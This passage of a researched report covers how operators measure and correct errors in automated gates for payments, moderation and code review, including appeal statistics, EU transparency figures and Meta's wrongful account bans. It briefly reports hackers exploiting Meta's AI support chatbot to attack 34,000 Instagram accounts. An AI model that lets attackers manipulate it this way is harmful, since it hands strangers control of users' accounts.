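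A single draw should also apply to every payment attempt in a checkout session. A thief may try the same card many times, and separate draws would make the estimates inaccurate because Manapat's method assumes that the released events are independent of each other. Separate draws would also let a thief succeed by repetition. With a 2 per cent chance on each attempt, a thief who tried 50 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one payment through.

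### Releasing more near the threshold

Manapat recommends releasing more of the payments that score just above the threshold and very few of those with the highest scores. The model is least certain near the threshold, which is also where the operator might want to change the policy. Because the chance of release now varies, each released payment counts for 1 divided by its own chance of release. Suppose the operator splits the 5,795 blocks into two groups.

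| Blocked payments | Number | Chance of release | Released | Fraud among them | Each stands for | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Higher scores | 1,795 | 1% | 18 | 6 | 100 | 600 |

This plan also lets through 16 frauds, but it releases 218 payments instead of 116. Without the weights, fraud would seem to make up 7 per cent of the blocks (16 out of 218). Applying the weights corrects the estimate to 13.8 per cent (800 out of about 5,800).

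In the lower-scoring group, 10 of 200 payments were fraudulent. This 5 per cent rate is slightly above the 4.8 per cent at which blocking breaks even in this example, but the sample is too small to justify keeping the threshold, because it is consistent with a true rate between about 2 and 9 per cent. The operator needs several more rounds before changing anything.

Releasing payments at different rates makes the overall estimate a little less certain, because the estimate then depends heavily on six frauds that count for 100 payments each. Stripe had an extreme version of this problem. If a system releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released counts for 10,000. Stripe's precision and recall, measured over the previous 90 days, jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left that period. Setting a minimum chance of release limits the problem. *Off-policy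 Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compares several ways of making such estimates at a large payment company.

A merchant can use the released payments to test any number of new models and thresholds, whereas an ordinary live trial compares only the versions running in it. But few merchants use this method. For *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*, Mattei and Inhofe (2024) surveyed 200 American and British merchants for the research firm Datos Insights. Of those that track wrongful declines, 16 per cent in the US and 24 per cent in the UK deliberately approve some suspicious payments to see what happens. About a third look for customers who try again and succeed, which misses everyone who gives up after the first refusal.

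### When release is unacceptable

An operator can check whether a gate was right to block items by giving a random sample of them to specialists who don't know the gate's score. This works even when releasing an item as a test would be too dangerous, because the operator still has the item. For example, publishing a suspected image of child abuse would harm the child, and merging suspicious code may let it steal passwords. Security engineers can also run suspicious code in an isolated environment with no real data or credentials.

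Expert review shows what the experts think, which may differ from what would have happened. If the rulebook is wrong, the gate and the reviewers will make the same mistake and the audit will miss it. Having two specialists judge some of the items separately at least shows how often the rules leave room for disagreement.

Some payments are too large to release as an experiment. A bank can phone a random sample of the customers whose payments it blocked, although a customer being manipulated by a fraudster may insist that everything is fine. The bank can also study similar payments that scored just below the threshold, much as Tan and colleagues did with payments at Coinbase. This works only if the relationship between score and fraud is about the same on both sides of the threshold, so it is least reliable for the payments with the highest scores.

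### What successful appeals can prove

The share of appeals that succeed is not the gate's error rate, as YouTube's 2020 figures showed, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those it blocked. Someone who loses an account they earn a living from is more likely to appeal than someone who loses a comment.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains why a platform must have made at least as many wrongful removals as there are successful appeals. All three authors work at Meta, but the paper is theoretical and uses no data from the company. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself has admitted was wrong, so the minimum holds regardless of which users appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and aims to be wrong about no more than 3 per cent of them, or 30,000. If it reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, it has missed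 its target, unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were not real admissions of error, for example because the platform had changed its policy in the meantime.

The same reasoning works for missed violations. If users' reports lead the platform to remove another 140,000 posts that it had wrongly left up, its recall can't be above about 88 per cent, even if most users never report anything.

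These checks can prove that a gate is doing badly, but they can't prove that it is doing well. A platform could make its result look better by rejecting more appeals. It also has to count only reversals of the removals it is measuring, or a burst of old cases could make this month's gate look much worse than it is.

Agarwal and colleagues first tried a different alarm, which went off when successful appeals exceeded the highest error count consistent with a random audit. It didn't work as a test of quality because a good audit finds more errors when the gate gets worse, which raises the limit and keeps the alarm silent. If the alarm does go off, it is most likely because the audit and the appeal records cover different sets of posts.

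### How delayed labels hide drift

*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that disputed charges can arrive months after a payment. A chart of fraud by month of payment can therefore show an improvement while the gate is getting worse. Suppose a gate normally misses 200 frauds a month, and 30 per cent of the disputes arrive by the end of the same month. In March it starts missing twice as many, 400 a month. Only 120 of those disputes have arrived by the end of March, which looks like a fall from January's final total of 200. The operator should compare the disputes that had arrived by the end of each month. By the end of January, 60 disputes over January payments had arrived, so the March figure is double.

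Comparing months at the same age shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels alone can't guarantee the current error rate. Two banks could have identical records up to today, while the gate is now approving only honest payments at one and only fraudulent payments at the other. To draw any conclusion about today's error rate, the operator has to assume a limit on how fast conditions can change.

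Deng makes that assumption explicit. Suppose a bank will let its gate approve payments without human review only if fewer than 1 per cent of them are fraudulent. Random audits show that the rate was at most 0.6 per cent, but their evidence is 60 days old on average. If the bank assumes that the rate can rise by at most 0.005 percentage points a day, it adds 0.3 points for those 60 days and gets 0.9 per cent, so the gate may continue. If the rate could rise twice as fast, the total is 1.2 per cent and the payments go back to human reviewers.

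Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three public sets of financial data. With no drift assumed, the method let the gate decide 84, 67 and 81 per cent of cases alone. But people still had to look at 24, 46 and 43 per cent of all cases, because they had to do the audits as well as review the held cases. In the third set, of blockchain transactions, the audits took more reviewing time than the held cases did. More audits allow automation sooner, but too many use up the time it was meant to save.

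### Early signs of trouble

The simplest sign of trouble available before any labels arrive is a change in the share of items that the gate blocks. At a million payments a day, chance alone would move the total of 5,795 blocks by about 150 in either direction. Real traffic varies more than that, so the operator should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. A day with 8,000 blocks needs an explanation. The gate may be correctly stopping an attack, and someone can usually find out within an hour by reading 50 of the new blocks.

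The distribution of scores is also worth watching, especially the share of items at the extremes. Doing so would have revealed Cloudflare's zeros within minutes. But Deng warns that changes in scores don't show whether the error rate has changed. Scores can shift harmlessly during a holiday sale or stay the same while fraudsters learn to look like ordinary customers.

If reviewers normally overrule the gate in 5 per cent of held cases and the figure rises to 12 per cent, either the gate or the incoming items have probably changed. A fall is harder to interpret, because reviewers overrule less both when the gate makes fewer mistakes and when they are tired. The planted cases described earlier can show which is happening.

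The operator should break complaints down by language, region and type of customer. If a group that makes 2 of every 100 complaints starts making three times as many, the total rises by only 4 per cent, which is easy to miss. Groups that rarely complain also need regular audits, since they may be silent only because the form isn't in their language.

It also helps to run a fixed set of old items through the gate every day. If their scores change, the model or its data supply has changed. If their scores stay the same while the block rate changes, the incoming items have changed.

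Some systems respond to these signs automatically. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk system for online shopping that starts retraining when a seven-day average of its main health indicator falls by 5 per cent. After one trigger, the indicator recovered over about a week. Automatic retraining is reasonable when people have corrected the new labels, as they do in that system. But if a data feed has broken, the new model would learn from the faulty data, so a person should check for ordinary faults like this before the retrained model goes live.

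### Reverts and incidents in code review

In code review, reverts are the quickest label for a wrongful pass, but an ambiguous one, since a team may revert a change because a customer disliked the feature. An incident that engineers trace to a particular change is much better evidence, but few bugs cause incidents.

An audit shows how much both measures miss. Suppose a gate approves 1,000 changes and engineers later revert 4 of them. Experienced reviewers then read a random 100 of the 1,000 and find 5 with real defects. That suggests about 50 defective changes, with a plausible range of about 16 to 113, so the reverts account for a small part of them. Reviewers also miss defects, so the team should trace later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and update the count, perhaps after three months and again after a year.

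Wrongful blocks are easy to miss. A developer who thinks the gate is wrong may rewrite good code because that is quicker than arguing, and the record will then show that the developer accepted the finding. When developers override the gate and nothing breaks, that is weak evidence that the block was wrong, because people mostly override it when they are sure of their code. A senior engineer who reads a random sample of blocked changes in their original form will get a fairer estimate of how many blocks were wrong.

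### Error figures in EU transparency reports

Since 2025, platforms have had to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals in a common EU template. Accuracy here means the share of all verdicts that were right. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results, which cover the second half of 2025.

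The three figures can be used to check each other. If a platform calculated accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r* on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules must be

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
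|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

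Facebook could miss almost half of all violations and still have near-perfect accuracy, because most posts are harmless. TikTok's figures suggest that almost everything in the set it measured was a violation. A gate that removed everything in such a set would have a precision of about 96 per cent, so TikTok's 97.6 per cent is only a small improvement. Snapchat must have used different items for different figures, or averaged them in a way that means the usual mathematical relationship between them no longer holds.

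YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software removed 15 of every 10,000 violating items. The figure may count only what the software removed by itself, since it sends many videos to human reviewers. The precision figure is more informative, because it shows that nearly 14 per cent of automatic removals were wrong by YouTube's own measure.

The European Commission says that the template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Error rates are harder to compare, because only Facebook and Instagram gave the required breakdown for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven languages; Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country; and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The reported volumes also don't always match the EU's database of individual decisions. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under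 its terms, while the database contained about 170,000.

The rules set no formula for accuracy, so a platform could have people re-examine a random sample, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, or it could count every removal that no complaint has overturned as correct. Under the second method, rejecting more complaints raises the reported accuracy. The template does require platforms to explain their method, which is an improvement if they comply. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many had given no clear method for the statistics in their earlier reports. Platforms still don't have to set a target in advance, so they break no commitment when they report a bad figure.

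Measurement is also becoming automated. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would use AI to help measure how common violating content is. That could allow much larger samples, but if the measuring model misses the same violations as the gate, the estimate will leave them out, so people should keep checking a random part of the sample.

### Estimates of wrongly declined payments

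Published estimates of the sales merchants lose to wrongful declines range from $11 billion to more than $440 billion a year. Differences in the regions and years they cover explain only part of the spread.

The best-known high figure is $443 billion for 2021, nearly 70 times the expected loss from fraud. ClearSale's *False Declines Lead to More Losses than Fraud* attributes it to a projection by Aite Group, a research firm that had surveyed 100 executives at mid-sized American companies. ClearSale sponsored the study, and it sells fraud screening that promises to approve more good orders.

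Aite later became part of Datos Insights, whose own estimates are much lower. Mattei and Inhofe put the worldwide loss at $133 billion for 2022 and about $174 billion for 2024. They applied an average decline rate of 1.51 per cent to all online sales worldwide, including sales between businesses. The rate comes from the 200 American and British merchants in their survey, so they are assuming that merchants in countries such as Brazil and India make mistakes at the same rate. Signifyd, another seller of fraud screening, cites the same projection as $231 billion for 2026.

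An earlier report from the same research firm found a rate of 1.16 per cent. Experian (2022) applied that rate to American online sales of $960 billion and got $11 billion. This estimate is the lowest mainly because it covers only one country.

Another common figure, $118 billion, comes from *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015), a paper sponsored by Riskified, which also sells fraud screening. The researchers surveyed 3,200 American consumers in November 2014 and found that 15 per cent of cardholders had had at least one legitimate payment declined in the past year. This is a share of cardholders, not of payments. The $118 billion is the value of the declined payments, and some of those customers will have paid with another card soon afterwards.

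Oxford Economics' *Black Boxes and Paradoxes* (2020), a study with the payment company Checkout.com, reports that wrongful declines cost merchants $20.3 billion in a year, but that $12.7 billion of this went to competitors and only $7.6 billion disappeared altogether. Large estimates are still being published, however. Radar Tecnológico's *Ecommerce loses billions each year to failed payment approvals* cites a 2026 estimate of more than $440 billion from Yuno, another payment company. That figure is suspiciously close to Aite's old projection, though this may be a coincidence.

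Comparing these totals with fraud losses is misleading, because a shop loses only its profit on a declined sale but usually loses the goods in a fraudulent one. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, the $174 billion of lost sales in 2024 would mean about $17 billion of lost profit. Mattei and Inhofe expected merchants to lose $29 billion to fraud in the same year. Lost profit would be higher if some declined customers never returned, but a lot of them would have to leave for wrongful declines to cost 70 times as much as fraud.

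Merchants' own estimates of how many orders they wrongly reject are not much more reliable. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of 1,278 people who work on payments and fraud, about two-thirds of the fraud specialists thought their company wrongly rejected between 2 and 10 per cent of orders. Mattei and Inhofe compared merchants' guesses with rates calculated from their data. Only 12 per cent of merchants believed their rate was 3 per cent or higher, but the calculated rate was above that level for 44 per cent of them.

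## Telling affected people and hearing their appeals

People wrongly blocked by a gate often know things its operator doesn't, such as that a stranger had taken over their account. An appeal lets them tell someone who can undo the mistake. Whether it works depends on a few practical details, several of which were missing when Meta banned accounts in 2025 and 2026.

### What a working appeal needs

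To appeal, a person has to know which rule the gate applied and to which item. A notice that an account "doesn't follow our rules" gives an honest person nothing specific to respond to. If the notice names a photo posted on 3 May and the rule on nudity, they can reply that the photo shows a sculpture.

Affected people also need a way to reply in writing. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta let people appealing against hate-speech removals pick a reason from a list. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that Meta received more than seven million of these appeals in February 2024, and that eight in ten users gave a reason. Of those, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. The Board gives no figures on whether this led to better decisions. A list is quick to process but rarely covers unusual cases such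 as a stolen account, so people also need space to explain in their own words.

The person or model that decides an appeal should not be the one that made the original decision. Suppose a gate wrongly bans 1,000 people and 500 of them appeal. If the same model reviews the same data and changes its verdict in 2 per cent of cases, 10 people get their accounts back. A reviewer who reads the users' replies and recognises 80 per cent of the mistakes would restore 400 accounts. People can also be reluctant to reverse their own decisions. According to SMEX, a digital-rights group in Lebanon, the Board recommended in October 2025 that Meta's reviewers should not hear appeals against their own decisions.

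A second automated check can catch a mistake. On 17 October 2026, Meta's security systems took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes Meta's explanation that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts in bursts, at about four times the earlier volume, which looked like bot traffic. About an hour later, an automated re-review found the error and restored the account. Meta has not said how the second check differed from the first.

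The deadline for deciding an appeal should also depend on how soon the harm would occur. The No Kings page was down for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not get back into the account until 5:33 pm New York time, according to Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends ‘No Kings Coalition’ Instagram account*. An answer the next day would have come after the protest. Most people can wait longer if the operator keeps their photos and messages until the appeal is over.

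Finally, people who can't log in have to be able to appeal. Some people who commented on the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) said they had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, and still got no useful help. Others said Meta had banned their new accounts because banned users may not open another one.

Thieves will also try to use the appeals route, so it needs a reliable identity check. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to a New York Times report that Infobae published in Spanish.

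### Strikes, thresholds and immediate bans

Meta can permanently disable an account in two ways, the slower of which is through strikes. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring longer restrictions, and Meta disables the account when the total reaches a threshold. Severe strikes have a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year, and some violations don't earn one. For most rules, for example, Meta gives no strike for a post more than 90 days old.

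Meta disables an account after a single violation only in what it calls egregious cases, such as child sexual exploitation, credible threats of violence and trade in high-risk drugs. The person gets no earlier warning, so a mistaken verdict means they lose the whole account at once.

Strikes give people more chances to object, but wrongful strikes can add up. Suppose a platform bans accounts that get ten strikes in a year, and its gate wrongly removes 0.5 per cent of harmless posts, issuing a strike each time. Someone who posts 1,000 harmless posts a year gets five wrongful strikes on average. If the mistakes are independent, about 3 per cent of such people will reach ten strikes without breaking a rule. The risk is much higher for a painter whose nudes the gate repeatedly misclassifies as pornography. A successful appeal should therefore cancel the strike as well as restore the post.

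The Oversight Board found Meta's published rules hard to follow and in places contradictory. One page says users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, while another says ten strikes. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. Many people would not notice this penalty, so the first one they notice could be a permanent ban. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period instead.

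A profile alone can also lead to a ban. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name. The account had posted only a profile picture, which showed leaders of a Romanian fascist movement. Two users reported the account, a human reviewer judged the picture, and Meta permanently disabled the account in February 2026. The owner did not appeal, but Meta referred the case to the Board, which announced it on 2 December.

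### Wrongful bans, admitted and alleged

Camille and Calvin Hanson run an English-teaching business from Portugal and have nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta marked their accounts for deletion, accusing them of fraud and deception. They appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not ask for another review. After the New York Times raised the case, Meta restored the account and apologised for its mistake.

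The newspaper had asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta said it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and broken child-safety rules, so Meta considered those bans correct but restored both accounts.

One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Its owner, Athenia Rodney, lives in Atlanta and had received alerts about logins from Seattle and Singapore shortly before the ban. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

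Meta has a point about the hacked accounts, because a gate should stop an account that is spreading abuse material, whoever controls it. But the owner still needs a way to get the account back. If the reviewer considers only whether the content broke a rule, every hacked user will lose the appeal, so the reviewer also has to check who posted it.

Other users report false accusations of child exploitation. In March 2026, CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* described two families whose daughters had lost their accounts. One daughter had used Instagram to show her dogs, and Meta told her family "We got this wrong" after the local station asked about the ban. The other, a high-school senior who said she posted artwork and pictures of friends, had not recovered her account, and Meta had refused further review.

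WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports on a private tutor and a student who sometimes works at a preschool. Both said Meta had accused them of child exploitation and never clearly explained what they had supposedly done. The student said Meta had cited privacy and security. They regained their accounts after the station contacted Meta, which did not comment. The restored accounts suggest Meta found no violation, but they are weaker evidence than an admission of error would be.

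The complaints have continued. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC, describes how Jasmine Ault in Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. Ault said Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had allegedly broken.

Meta's admissions show that it has wrongly banned people, in at least one case for child exploitation, and that its appeals process failed to correct at least one wrongful ban. Nobody outside Meta knows how many such bans there are. More than 65,000 people have signed a petition about account bans, but this isn't a count of wrongful bans, because some signers may never have lost an account and others may have deserved their ban.

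### Whether AI also decided the appeals

Many users believe that software banned them and then rejected their appeals. The New York Times report also says that AI increasingly handles appeals at Meta. But Meta's March 2026 post on AI enforcement says that people make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts.

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the newspaper that the company's older AI moderation tools had banned all five accounts. His statement answers the claim that the new tools caused these bans, but it does not explain who rejected the Hansons' appeal.

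The one confirmed example of an automatically refused appeal concerned a post. In 2023, Meta removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board found that Meta had based both decisions on a classifier's score, with no human review.

For account bans, the main evidence on whether people review appeals is how quickly Meta decides them. If Meta closed Ault's appeal within minutes, a careful human review is unlikely, but a person could have glanced at the case and agreed with the software. Software may also filter the appeals first and leave people to decide only those that remain, in which case "final decision" would be accurate but misleading. The Hansons waited a week, which fits either explanation. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many ban appeals it receives, what share a person decides and how long that person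 typically spends on each.

### The Oversight Board's decision of 4 June 2026

Until this year, the Oversight Board could review Meta's decisions about individual posts but not its account bans. Meta referred the first ban to the Board as a pilot. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the permanent ban because the images were credible threats to shoot her.

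The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached the ban. Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. When they first escalated her complaints, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore". It found the threats only after they escalated her complaints again. By then it had restricted the account ten times for other violations, but each restriction only stopped the account from broadcasting live.

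Meta was therefore leaving up death threats while it was banning innocent people. Changing a threshold can't fix both problems, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, Meta needs gates that are better at telling harmful posts and accounts from innocent ones, or more reviewers who see the right cases.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who said they did not understand why they were banned or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, and others described appeals that failed within moments. The comments show which problems recur but not how common wrongful bans are, because people with a grievance were the most likely to write.

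The Board set out five principles for Meta and other platforms:

1. Publish clear rules on bans, including the strike thresholds and the violations that lead to an immediate ban.
2. Give detailed reasons, including whether automation or a government request played a part, and keep them available to people who have lost their account.
3. Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
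4. Let people give written reasons when they appeal, and prioritise human review in edge cases.
5. Report how many accounts the platform bans, separating immediate bans from those based on strikes, with breakdowns by region and language.

The Board accepts that AI can help with appeals, but says that running the same automated process on the same inputs is not an effective review. The principles don't set a deadline for deciding an appeal, which is a significant gap for people who earn their living through an account. Sharing information under the third principle can also spread one platform's mistake to others. The EU's planned payment rules try to limit this problem among banks.

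Meta does not appear to have published a formal response. WMAR-2 News reported at the end of June that the company had not yet responded and had 60 days to do so. In January, before the decision, Meta promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement whatever the Board decided. This left Meta with little to do, because the Board upheld the ban and made no formal recommendations, since the case was a pilot. The Board expects to make recommendations in later account cases, which could include the Romanian one.

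In a statement on 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026) called for more review before a ban takes effect and said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error. It asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that can guarantee human review before Meta acts against important civic accounts. The Board also criticised Meta for wrongly restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. Even if cross-check protected accounts like these, someone like Ault would still depend on the ordinary appeal.

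### What reversal rates can show

In the European Union, internal appeals and the outside dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act both often go the user's way.

| Who reviewed the decisions | Decisions reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, through internal appeals, in the Act's first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies, disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
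| Appeals Centre Europe, all disputes where it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions where it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, cases with a full legal review, 2025 | Not stated | 72.1% |

The figures in the first two rows come from the European Commission. Like the YouTube appeal figures, none of these percentages is an error rate for all decisions. The out-of-court bodies also accept only some of the disputes they receive.

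An appeal body's reversal rate also depends on how it counts cases. The transparency report of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, covers 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those defaults as reversals raises the rate from 59 to 88 per cent, but they reflect the platform's failure to cooperate and are no evidence that the original verdicts were wrong.

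Account suspensions are the weakest part of the data. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but ruled after seeing the content in fewer than 150, or under 3 per cent. Platforms said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. If platforms find the evidence more easily when a suspension was clearly right, the 35 per cent figure understates how often suspensions are wrong. It could also be an overstatement, and there are too few cases to tell.

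Among the decisions it reviewed, the Centre also reversed 63 per cent of those that left reported content up, compared with 52 per cent of removals. So the disputes point to errors both in leaving content up and in removing it, as the Oversight Board's case did.

Winning an appeal to an outside dispute body often changes nothing, because platforms don't have to follow its decision. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, while Meta did so in about 13 per cent. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases involving TikTok and under 7 per cent of those involving Meta. User Rights has an interest in showing that platforms should take its decisions seriously, but such a large gap between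 two platforms is hard to attribute to bias.

The people with the most serious complaints may have no outside body to turn to. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which rules out many cases like Rodney's and those in Maryland. Hungary's dispute body has also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack. Users can still go to court, but that is expensive and slow. The Centre itself takes 65 days on average.

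### Blocked payments and refused code changes

Bank customers and developers usually have better recourse than social media users, but for different reasons.

| What the person needs | Bank customer with a blocked payment or account | Developer with a refused change |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and the item | The payment is obvious, but the reason may be vague or secret | A comment on the exact lines of code |
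| A way to answer | Confirm the payment in an app, call or write | Reply under the comment |
| A new decider | Bank staff, then often an ombudsman or court | A colleague or the code's owner |
| A deadline | In the EU, normally 15 business days for a payment complaint | Usually none, but colleagues can answer the same day |
| A route when locked out | Phone or branch, with identity documents | Rarely needed |

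For an ordinary card payment, the quickest appeal is a message asking the customer to confirm the purchase. It gives the bank new information within seconds, and a thief who has only the card number can't answer it. The message works badly when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will confirm. If a shop's own fraud tool rejected the order, the bank can't help, and the customer may not know which company rejected it.

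A blocked bank account is more serious, and the customer may learn less about it. A bank that has reported a customer for suspected money laundering generally isn't allowed to tell them, in case they move the money or destroy evidence, so an innocent customer can go weeks without an explanation. But customers can prove their identity much more easily than on Instagram, because the bank already knows who they are. In the UK, they can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Its decision is binding if the customer accepts it, unlike the rulings of the EU's dispute bodies for platforms.

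A developer can see the code, the finding and often the rule, and can ask a colleague who understands all three. At Meta, a change that RADAR doesn't approve goes to a human reviewer, so the developer doesn't have to appeal. Volunteers who contribute to open-source projects are worse off, because the maintainers don't owe them an answer. But these volunteers can still copy the code and use their own version, whereas a banned Instagram user can't take their followers elsewhere.

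### How much to explain

The main argument for saying less is that offenders learn from explanations. If a bank tells a fraudster that it blocked a payment because the device was new, the fraudster will use an older device next time. People who post hate speech also adapt to what platforms remove. The Oversight Board describes a Polish post that Meta's automated systems missed. It showed curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves, to urge transgender people to kill themselves.

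Offenders can also learn a system's rules without explanations, because every decision gives them some information. Suppose a bank blocks all payments from new devices above a secret amount between €1 and €1,000. A thief with enough stolen cards can find that amount to the nearest euro in about ten attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. The bank can make this harder by limiting repeated attempts, but explaining its decisions would still help the thief. Honest customers don't run such tests, so withholding explanations hurts them more than it hurts a persistent thief.

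Publishing strike thresholds has a similar drawback. If a platform bans accounts at ten strikes, a spammer with 1,000 accounts can break the rules 9,000 times without losing one. But even if the threshold is secret, a spammer could discover it by getting one account banned. A better defence than secrecy is to link accounts that the same person controls, as Meta did when it disabled other accounts belonging to the man who threatened the journalist.

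Explanations can also prevent violations. Meta now warns people who are about to post something that may break its rules, and these warnings appeared on more than 100 million pieces of content over 12 weeks in 2023. Some people will have responded by removing an insult and others by disguising it. The Board's figures don't show how many did each, so we can't tell from them whether the warnings help more than they harm.

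In most cases, an operator can name the rule and the item while keeping the score, the signals and their weights secret. Someone who posted a threat already knows what they wrote, so quoting it back reveals very little. This is harder when the gate acts on behaviour, as with No Kings, because describing the behaviour also reveals the signal. In such cases, the operator can name the general concern, such as automated traffic, and say what evidence would resolve it.

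Child exploitation cases need more care, since a platform can't send the user the image and may have to avoid alerting a suspect. But it can usually give the date of the post and the device and city of the login. Those details would have helped someone like Rodney show that a hacker was responsible. If even these details could harm an investigation, a specialist who took no part in the ban should review the full evidence.

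Secrecy does further harm in these cases, because Meta warns users that it reports child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. CBS News cites published accounts of an investigator's testimony that false AI reports were overwhelming the people who look for real abusers. If an appeal shows that a report was wrong, the platform should correct the report as well as restore the account.

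The time it takes to review appeals is a stronger argument than secrecy for giving some accounts less process. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, five members of the Integrity Institute (a group of platform-safety professionals), note in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person can use a script to create hundreds of accounts a second. If a platform gets 10,000 appeals a day and each takes five minutes, it needs about 140 reviewers working six hours each. If scripts send 9,000 of those appeals, about 125 of the reviewers spend their day on spam.

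Skeadas and colleagues would therefore require human review before a permanent ban only if the account is established and run by a person. Platforms could penalise scripted accounts in bulk. They would also consider temporary restrictions while a review or appeal is under way. These rules would have protected the Hansons, whose business had years of activity. They would do less for a real newcomer whom the gate mistakes for a script, so the platform should have a person hear the appeal of anyone who passes an identity check.

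## Preparing for outages and mass wrong verdicts

Appeals correct mistakes one person at a time, which is too slow when a gate stops working or wrongly blocks thousands of people in a week. An operator needs a plan for both before launch.

### When the gate gives no verdict

A gate gives no verdict when its model crashes, takes too long or can't get the data it needs. The operator can set the gate to fail open (pass everything), fail closed (block everything), hold items until somebody can judge them, or fall back on simple rules that don't need the model. If nobody has chosen, the software will do one of these by accident.

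| | Fail open | Fail closed | Hold | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Unreviewed code reaches users | All work stops, including urgent repairs | Colleagues review by hand | Merge only if tests pass and no protected file changes |
| Post | Harmful posts spread until someone finds them | Nobody can post | Bearable for a few risky posts | Block known banned images, limit new accounts |
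| Payment | Thieves get through | Honest customers can't pay | Possible for a transfer, not at a till | Approve small amounts, limit attempts per card |

It is usually best to hold code changes, because a colleague can review them and a few hours' delay does little harm. But if a change would end the outage, an on-call engineer should be able to merge it with one other person's approval, and the gate can review it afterwards.

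Most posts are harmless and lose their value quickly, so a moderation gate should normally fail open and check the posts later. Matching against banks of known illegal images should run on separate machines, so that it keeps working when the model fails.

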